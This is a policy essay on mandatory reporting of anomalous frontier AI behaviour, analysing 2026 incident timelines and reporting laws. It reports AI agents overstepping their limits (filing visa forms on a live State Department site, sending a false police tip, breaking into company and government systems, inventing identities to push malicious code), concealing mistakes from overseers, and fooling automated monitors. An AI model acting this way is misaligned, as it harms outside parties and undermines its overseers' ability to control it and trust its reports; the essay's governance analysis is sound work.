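# Mandatory reporting of anomalous frontier AI behaviour and the incentives to delay it

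## What it means to report an anomaly and wait for an answer

Mandatory reporting of anomalous AI behaviour requires a company that trains the most capable AI models to tell a public authority when a model does something the company neither instructed nor expected. California, the European Union and China already require some kind of report. A stricter version adds a duty to wait, which bars the company from taking a larger or riskier step until the authority has answered. This duty is harder to design and defend than a requirement to report.

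One case that such a rule would govern occurred in 2026, when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, gave a model it was testing a practice copy of a visa application form to fill in. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The model filed one application in May and nineteen in August, according to a department official cited in TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. All twenty were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October. A day later it published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*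 (2026), which mentions that the company had also briefed the White House.

Someone at Anthropic had to decide whom to tell and whether to continue. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the company decided to cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone outside the company took part in that decision or will take part in reversing it.

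### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually set a more precise threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, and sometimes on revenue. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, as METR's *frontier ai regulations* explains. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set it ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

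An *anomaly* is model behaviour that departs from what the developer instructed or expected, whether or not it causes harm. The first stray visa application was an anomaly from the moment the model submitted it in May, though Anthropic says nobody at the company knew about it until September.

An *incident* is narrower because it must meet a rule's definition of what a developer has to report. Definitions differ, and whether the visa applications count depends on the wording. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares several. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, counts events that caused harm to people, property or the environment, or that infringed human rights. Twenty forms that the department never processed are unlikely to qualify. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged harms and "near harm" events,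 so it might include the forms. A third definition, from AIAAIC, a register of AI controversies, covers only events that become public. It would be a poor basis for a reporting duty because developers would only have to report events that were already public.

Statutes are no more uniform. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers loss of control of a model where it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). On the public facts, the visa applications fit neither clause. They fit much better under guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026, a week after Anthropic's disclosure. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an AI "control incident" under this guidance occurs when an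 agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. The definition does not require harm to an outsider. It excludes cases where an agent misbehaves because an attacker fed it malicious instructions, since the agent was then acting on instructions.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm or become an incident but did not. Whether the visa applications were a near miss depends on how the rule defines an incident. If an incident requires harm, they were at most a near miss, since a complete form might have gone into processing. If an incident requires only that the agent left its task, the applications were an incident, and a near miss would be a run in which the model opened the live site but somebody stopped it before it submitted anything.

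The *trigger* is the condition that makes an event reportable. If the trigger were departure from the assigned task, Anthropic would have owed a report as soon as it discovered the May application, whereas a harm trigger would have required no report about the visas. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other security-critical sectors define incidents by clear criteria and include near misses and precursors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would leave most anomalies and near misses to voluntary reporting. It argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that broad triggers would make important reports harder to find among the rest. This recommendation calls for some caution because the Forum's members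 are the companies that would have to file, though a flood of trivial reports would also burden the authority.

A *reporting clock* is the time a rule allows for a report, counted from a defined moment, and the choice of moment can matter more than the number of days. SB 53 allows 15 days for a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a 15-day clock had applied to the visa applications, Anthropic's notice to the State Department would have been on time or very nearly so counting from discovery in late September, but roughly four months late counting from the first application. Philadelphia police counted from the event when they complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" a false tip that another Claude model had sent them in July (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government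 sites and fake police tip*).

An *escalation* is a step that raises the stakes: more training, more autonomy, wider access or public release. For the model that filed the visa forms, it might be another round of training, or permission to work on live websites without supervision. A *hold* is a period in which the developer may not escalate after an anomaly. It need not stop all work, so Anthropic's engineers could keep reading logs and repairing the test environment. The rule would have to specify whether they could run the same evaluation again, which matters in this case because nineteen of the twenty applications came about three months after the first.

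An *acknowledgement* is the authority's statement that it has read and assessed the report. It ends the hold or sets conditions. An automatic receipt does not count as an acknowledgement, but the authority need not find the system safe to give one. For instance, an official might reply that the State Department has dealt with the forms and that training may continue as long as the model has no access to live government sites. *Clearance* is the authority's positive decision that work may resume, and the official who gives it takes on some responsibility for what the model does next. An acknowledgement mainly confirms that someone competent has looked at the report and has no further demands for now.

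Authorities can also fail to answer, so a rule needs a *default rule* for whether the developer may proceed or must keep waiting once the deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which a US government body would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but a developer could release the model if the evaluator missed its deadline. The institute objects that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the evaluator had the staff and tools to keep up. If Anthropic had sent its report on the visa forms to an overworked office under that default, it would have waited for a fixed period and received no judgement. If the default were to keep waiting, the same office could have stopped Anthropic's training indefinitely without deciding to.

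### What a report is for

A reporting rule can serve emergency response, learning across the industry, or accountability, and a deadline that suits one of these goals can undermine another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and lists seven features that a designer has to settle. These include the policy goal, who receives the reports, and what happens after they arrive. The last two depend heavily on the goal.

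An emergency report should reach whoever can limit the damage within hours, even if it is short and partly wrong. For the visa forms, it would have gone to the people who run the State Department's website, with enough detail to find the applications and an assurance that the test had stopped. A British think tank had this purpose in mind when it proposed that government coordinate the response to major incidents where speed is critical, as described in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. Speed was lacking in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were behind it. In the visa case, it was too late for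 a useful emergency report by the time Anthropic noticed anything, because the last application was already weeks old.

Other developers could still learn from the incident in October. They would want to know why the model treated a live website as a fair substitute for a practice page, whether their own models do the same, and which safeguard would have caught it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives such learning as a main reason for collecting reports. It says that reports pooled across companies let regulators and industry learn continuously and coordinate their remedies, and narrow the gap between what developers and government know. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will yield premature and unreliable reports, and this advice holds up well whatever its members' interests. A report written for learning can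 therefore wait some weeks. It is most useful to engineers and researchers, who have little need to know which company or employee was at fault. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that in aviation, the international standard on accident investigation requires investigation of near misses under a no-blame principle.

Reports meant for accountability must include the names. Their readers are regulators, courts, the people affected and the public, who want to establish what the company knew, when it knew it, and what it did next. The deadline need not be very short, but it must be fixed and run from a moment that outsiders can verify, or nobody can prove that a report was late. These readers make candour risky for the company. Hoefer observes that a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, helps people trying to prevent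 the next incident but is just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. An engineer writing about the visa applications for other engineers will include the embarrassing details, but a company lawyer who expects a court to read the same document will try to remove them.

To prevent further trouble, a hold should begin with the brief early report, within hours or days of discovery. But the authority can seldom assess the anomaly properly until it has the analysis of the cause, which takes longer. So a rule with a hold probably needs at least two reports, a quick one that starts the hold and a fuller one that allows the authority to end it.

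### Report only, report and wait, prior approval

Most existing arrangements are *report only*, meaning the developer files a report and then carries on as it sees fit. Under such a rule, Anthropic could tell the authority about the visa forms and resume training the same model later that day. SB 53's reporting duty works this way. So does the demand the White House's new Super Intelligence Force made on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, that AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. TVN24, citing Axios, noted that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The October guidance from the three agencies goes further. It recommends pausing similar agents after an incident and verifying, before work restarts, that the strengthened controls would have caught it. But the guidance is voluntary, and it leaves the decision to restart with the developer's own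 leadership.

Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires a provider that detects illegal content or misuse to promptly stop the generation, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). As summarised there, the article does not require the provider to wait for a reply before it starts again.

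Under *prior approval*, the strictest regime, the developer needs permission for every significant step, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Anthropic would have had to apply before it trained the model further or gave it a browser with access to live sites. Its great advantage is that it does not depend on the developer noticing or reporting an anomaly. But it requires an authority with enough expertise to judge every significant step by every frontier developer, and it delays the many steps that would have caused no trouble.

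*Report and wait* falls between them. The developer works freely until an anomaly meets the trigger, and then it may not escalate until the authority has acknowledged the report. The authority's workload grows with the number of reportable anomalies rather than with the number of steps that developers take. Developers sometimes stop voluntarily. Anthropic paused some training and cybersecurity evaluations after earlier unauthorised actions by its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Under the rule, unlike in a voluntary pause, the developer no longer decides alone whether its own anomaly matters.

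The reactions to the October disclosure show why requiring developers to wait for an answer could make a difference. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it considered them significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The Super Intelligence Force, in a statement carried in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic's description is the more accurate one for the harm to the visa system, which was close to nil. But low harm does not settle whether a model that swaps a practice task for a real one is ready for more training or more freedom, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Under a report-only rule, the company's view prevails by default. Under report and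 wait, the authority would have to agree, or at least decline to object, before the next escalation. The developer would still be the first to decide whether the trigger had been met, and it could report only what it had found.

The central difficulty is that a hold makes a report both more useful to the authority and more burdensome to the developer. Officials read the report while their answer can still change what the developer does, but filing it starts a delay whose length the developer doesn't control. The developer also usually knows about the anomaly first. Between late September and 8 October, as far as the public record shows, only Anthropic knew where the twenty applications had come from. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will rationally share less in voluntary forums if what they share can trigger a duty to report. A duty to stop work is a heavier consequence than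 a duty to file a form, so developers would probably be even more tempted to stay silent, or to conclude that a stray visa application was only a glitch in the test.

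## How quickly AI developers reported incidents in 2026

The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police has one of the most complete timelines of any AI incident in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company met with the police the next day and published its account the day after that. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the model sent the tip, but by its own account the company did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days.

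A delay like this has up to three parts. Time to detect runs from the event until someone at the developer recognises it. Time to decide runs from then until the developer decides to tell an outsider, and time to tell runs from that decision until the message reaches a person who can act on it. Better monitoring can shorten the time to detect. A legal deadline that runs from discovery shortens only the other two parts, so in Philadelphia even a duty to report within an hour would have saved only about nine of the 81 days.

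### Who noticed first

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, reconstructs the sequence from both companies' reports. The agents gained access between 10 and 12 July. Hugging Face's security software connected the first signals but failed to alert the on-call staff. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and published the finding the next day.

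According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, so evidence of it had been in the records for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

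The October disclosures came from a later stage of the review. Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as those of the summer and only later for milder ones, according to its explanation quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Besides the visa forms and the police tip, the search found a model that had run commands on a university's server and others that had reached public data available only for a fee, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. PJ Media, an opinion site, also cites a State Department official who dates the nineteen August applications to 2025. Other accounts give the month without the year, so the year is unsettled. If the official is right, the single application from May 2026 came last, and the August ones went unnoticed for more than a year.

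The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found misbehaviour in its own evaluations. Lemieux and Abouzeid count 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute made the findings public on 4 August, a week after the last run, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The disclosure did not depend on either developer deciding to report.

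The largest body of outside evidence comes from Transluce, an independent research lab. Its researchers searched the public records of urlquery.net, a free service that opens and scans suspicious web addresses, and found some 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first clear case to 6 March 2026. That is at least two months earlier than any previously known activity, including the Hugging Face attack and an attack on the software registry RubyGems that began in May. Cruder attempts date back to November 2025, but the researchers are less confident that the same agents made them.

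Between 25 May and 21 June, the agents in the Transluce data tried to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues found no sign that the attempts succeeded, and they tie two of them to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) adds that the agents got the Australian file they wanted, which was public, by another route.

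A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported failed attempts by AI agents to hack the websites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* dates the attempts to between 28 May and 17 June and says the department learned of the one against it on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. Nobody has confirmed whose agents they were, though OpenAI said it was looking into the reports and had contacted Canadian officials.

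Other people have since found cases in the same scanning records. Rowan H-J (*OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, 2026) counted more than 16,500 scans of a UN trade statistics site between 13 April and 19 June, and inferred from labels and shared network addresses that OpenAI's agents were very probably responsible. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that a fleet of agents that took data from Alibaba's maps was little more than a week old when researchers described it. Their preliminary report says the fleet was likely Tencent's. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's finding, from 14 October, that Grok 4.5 and models from the MiniMax and GLM families tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs.

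OpenAI discovered for itself that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It then took a month to tell the government, by email to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about intrusions into Australian government websites on 23 September. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives even less detail on Meta, mentioning only that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

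### The dates

In the table below, "unknown" means that the accounts in the last column give no date. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise. If the affected organisation is a public body, one message could count as notice to both the victim and an authority.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to an authority | Publication | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
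| Early Claude Opus 4.6 and outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September | Anthropic; Lemieux and Abouzeid |
| Agents using urlquery.net | From 6 March; hacking attempts 25 May to 21 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 23 September, by Transluce | Cable and colleagues |
| Agents and the UN trade statistics site | 13 April to 19 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 26 September, by an outside researcher | Rowan H-J |
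| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; third organisation not yet reached by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Agents and RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Before 23 September | Cable and colleagues |
| Claude model and US visa forms | May and August; year of the August forms disputed | Late September | 8 October | State Department 8 October; White House task force 9 October | 9 October | PJ Media; NDTV Profit |
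| Agents and US and Canadian government sites | 28 May to 17 June | Unknown | US Education Department 25 September; Canada unknown | As for those affected | 30 September, by Transluce | TechRadar; Cable and colleagues |
| OpenAI agent and Australian Medicare portal | Probably June | About a month before notice | Exact date unknown | As for those affected | 23 September, by the prime minister | Fischer and Presta; Cable and colleagues |
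| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 10 to 12 July | 20 July | Unknown; Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | EU AI Office, date unknown | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | Lemieux and Abouzeid; Fischer and Presta |
| Claude model and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police 7 October; White House task force 9 October | 9 October | Hindustan Times; NDTV Profit |
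| Claude and GPT agents in UK government tests | 25 to 28 July | Unknown | Unknown | The tester was itself a public body | 4 August, by the AI Security Institute | Lemieux and Abouzeid; Office of Rep. Casar |
| Probable Tencent agents and Alibaba's maps | From 28 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October, by outside researchers | Tom's Hardware |
| Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After a press enquiry, date unknown | Fischer and Presta |
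| Meta model and a company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The Next Web |

The June date for the Medicare breach is an inference. Cable and colleagues think the intrusions Albanese announced probably overlap with the ones they found on 20 and 21 June, and the breach may belong to the same burst of activity.

### Detecting, deciding and telling

Six cases have enough dates to separate detection from what followed. Companies do not normally publish the day they decided to report, so one column covers both the decision and the report.

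| Case | Time to detect | Time to decide and tell | From notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks | Unknown |
| Claude and three organisations | About 3 months or more for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |
| Visa forms | 4 to 5 months for the May form; about 13 for the August forms if they date from 2025 | Between 1 and 3 weeks | 1 day |
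| Medicare portal | Up to about 2 months, if June is right | About 1 month | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | 8 to 10 days from the intrusion | At most 1 day | Same day, if OpenAI gave no earlier notice |
| Philadelphia police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |

Detection took up most of the time in all four of Anthropic's rows. Anthropic says of the break-ins it disclosed in July that a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, and that neither of them knew. It accepts that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, could have exposed the problem sooner. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack without a monitor on the models' reasoning. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI has since reported that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is a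 developer's estimate about its own product, but it is specific enough for an outsider to test.

Detection can also be slow in cases that never reach the outside world. Lemieux and Abouzeid also report that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor that covered a fifth of the samples caught this after six weeks. In an Anthropic research exercise, several agents declined a task after reading one another's notes, and staff took three days to notice because the usual metrics looked normal. A rule that applies to anomalies as well as incidents would have to cover events like these, which no victim will report.

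Discovery can also be harder to date than the table suggests. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an OpenAI team saw problematic behaviour by the agents in late May, but escalating the concern did not produce an adequate response. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, and four days later the agents were again using it as a message board. If OpenAI discovered the problem when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, it took a day to report. If discovery means the first time an employee saw something wrong, it took over seven weeks, most of which was time to decide. The second reading is harsher, since nobody could have reported the attack in May, before it happened. But there was already an anomaly to report, more than a month before the intrusion.

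Members of Congress have pressed Anthropic on the same point. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, its evaluation partner, saw unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. It says the company's first reply left the question unanswered. Anthropic's three-day turnaround is impressive if nobody had seen anything earlier, but if somebody had, part of the months attributed to detection was spent deciding what to do.

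The Medicare case is the clearest example of a developer that knew about an incident and waited to report it. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. The email to a public inbox raises another problem, because the right official may read it some time after it was sent, and the government can't respond until then. Anthropic had a similar problem in July, when one of the three organisations was hard to reach.

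Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed quickly in July. In its September reassessment, the company says that its wish to do so limited its first analysis. The quick search missed a batch of records, so the January incident came to light only in August. In July, Anthropic had also attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty test set-up, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After six weeks of further work, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It had also been somewhat reassured in July by a model that stopped once it realised its target was real, but when researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

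An authority that let work resume because of the July post would have relied on an explanation that Anthropic withdrew in September. The early notice was still useful to the organisations involved, because they could start repairs in July whatever the cause turned out to be. Australian officials, by contrast, could do nothing about a breach that OpenAI had not yet mentioned. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that Anthropic changed its explanation of why the models had acted, but not its account of which models were involved. A developer can therefore report what happened well before it understands the cause.

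### Why accounts of the same delay differ

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting "unacceptable", though two months is closer to the time detection alone took. PJ Media puts the time from the tip to the notice at nearly three months. The White House statement carried by NDTV Profit mentions only that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, which makes the company appear at most about two weeks late. Hoefer uses the episode to argue that at least three clocks run in such cases.

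The police complaint fairly describes what the city experienced, but it merges two failings that need different remedies. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A police spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator read it, so it did little practical harm. But the police had no way of knowing that the message came from a test, and Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, although it had begun reviewing its test records five days after the tip.

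Fischer and Presta's figure of one month for the Medicare case starts when OpenAI discovered the breach. If the breach happened in June, the public learned of it about three months after it occurred. Their figure of nearly two months for Gemini has no stated starting point, and could run from the hacks or from the day Google learned of them. It ends with publication, so it doesn't show whether the three companies heard earlier. The delay varies most by starting point in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face's announcement, about ten days after OpenAI's agents got in, and more than seven weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw trouble.

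### The cases nobody can time

All these intervals come from incidents that someone detected and disclosed. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge the same limit in their study. It includes only cases in which an observer saw a departure and disclosed it, so it cannot estimate how common such behaviour is. An expert whom Reuters consulted suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The January incident remained undetected or undisclosed until August.

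The missing cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because averages exclude incidents that nobody has found yet, however long ago they happened. This bias is strongest for recent months. A report from October could include an agent's misstep from late September only if somebody caught it within weeks, as happened with the Alibaba maps. Transluce's data has a separate gap, because users of urlquery.net can make scans private and some agents tried to register for an account.

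For deciding and telling, the bias could run the other way and make developers look slower than they are. A developer that informed an authority within a day but never published would be absent from the table, even though it had done what a reporting rule requires. The public record therefore shows that some developers are slow to report what they know, but not that developers usually are. OpenAI and Google each let weeks pass in a case they later had to acknowledge.

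Only two of the sources show how common incidents were among the runs examined. The AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of its runs, but it had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic followed its first review of 141,006 runs with a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the four break-ins again and no other incidents as serious. But this search relied on a Claude model to assess other Claude models, and Anthropic found that the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript could lead some of its automated monitors to classify the behaviour as causing no real harm.

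## What current rules require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty, and China has had one for illegal content since 2023. But Fischer and Presta reviewed the rules on 30 November 2026 and found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the threshold in the state laws. Many of the delays in 2026 were longer than the deadlines in these laws, but a deadline starts only when an event meets the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

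### The definition that three states share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". California's governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois later adopted its definition. The first three kinds are unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) if it results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, is the only one that can apply before anyone has been harmed.

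A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime like theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An agent's break-in to a company's servers fits the conduct requirement well, but it is reportable as a harm only if it causes death, injury or damage on that scale, which no known incident of 2026 approached.

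Every company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must report qualifying incidents, even if the model is not on the market. The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

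New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats California's definition but cuts the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the large developers pay for its work.

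The laws' deadlines also run from different moments. California's runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a developer could argue that it had not discovered one until its lawyers agreed that the definition applied. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has. The "or" may be a problem, because a slow developer will prefer whichever moment came later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, avoids this by counting 72 hours from the reasonable belief alone. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after discovering it. If the tip counted as a critical safety incident at all, a report to the state at that pace would have met California's ordinary deadline and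 missed the 72-hour one by six days.

Illinois's enacted law requires developers to report incidents to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). This duty probably takes effect at the beginning of 2027, the date Fischer and Presta give. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that start on 1 January 2028. In the Senate's text, however, that date applies to safety frameworks and outside audits, and the duty to report incidents has no separate date.

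The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no civil penalty under these provisions if it doesn't. For a company just over the revenue threshold, California's maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

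All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislature argued that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Each state will instead publish an annual summary with anonymised figures. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Until these summaries are published, outsiders have no official count of the reports developers have filed.

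Officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's law allows its office to share these summaries too, but the permission in California and Illinois doesn't mention them. Arnold and Llerena object to limits of this kind because they expect internal use to yield much of the information that matters for national security.

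### What the deception clause leaves out

Only the fourth kind of incident could give a state early warning. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

The exclusion for evaluations sensibly avoids discouraging developers from testing for deception. Developers build tests that give a model a motive and an opportunity to deceive, to see whether it will. If they had to report every positive result, the companies that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports. But the exclusion also exempts the most controlled evidence of deception that a developer has from incident reporting. Even if a model deceived its developer in nine out of ten such tests, the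 developer would not have to file an incident report. Some of this evidence may still reach California through the summaries of internal risk that large developers send every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, but these summaries need not describe any particular test.

The exclusion is fairly narrow, since it covers only tests designed to bring out deception. If a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the clause can still apply. The clause's other conditions exclude much more. The deception must be aimed at the developer, so a model that misled only a customer or the police would not qualify, and neither would the agent that, in the UK government's tests, invented identities to fool a software maintainer. A model that bypasses a restriction without hiding anything has subverted a control but may not have deceived anyone.

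Developers need not report even clear deception by a model unless it is linked to catastrophic risk. In one of the plainest cases from 2026, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes while OpenAI was training the model. OpenAI could reasonably argue that hidden mistakes in training do not make mass casualties more likely. A regulator could reply that a model which hides small errors from its overseers may hide large ones too. The statute doesn't settle the dispute, and the developer decides first, usually before any official has heard of the event. Arnold and Llerena criticise this arrangement because the decision requires information that the report is supposed to produce.

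### The European and Chinese rules

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act, turns that phrase into days. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

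- two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Developers have more time to report a death than a power cut. This makes some sense if the early report is meant to limit damage, because a failing power grid can get worse by the hour.

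A European report must also contain much more than a Californian one, including the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. While the incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must also look for incidents outside their own records, in media reports, research papers and incident databases. Transluce and other outsiders found many of the 2026 cases in public scanning records, and a signatory that ignored such findings would struggle to claim that it knew of nothing to report.

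OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen note that companies that have not signed may face more requests for information and access to their models. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, but the Commission began enforcement only in August 2026.

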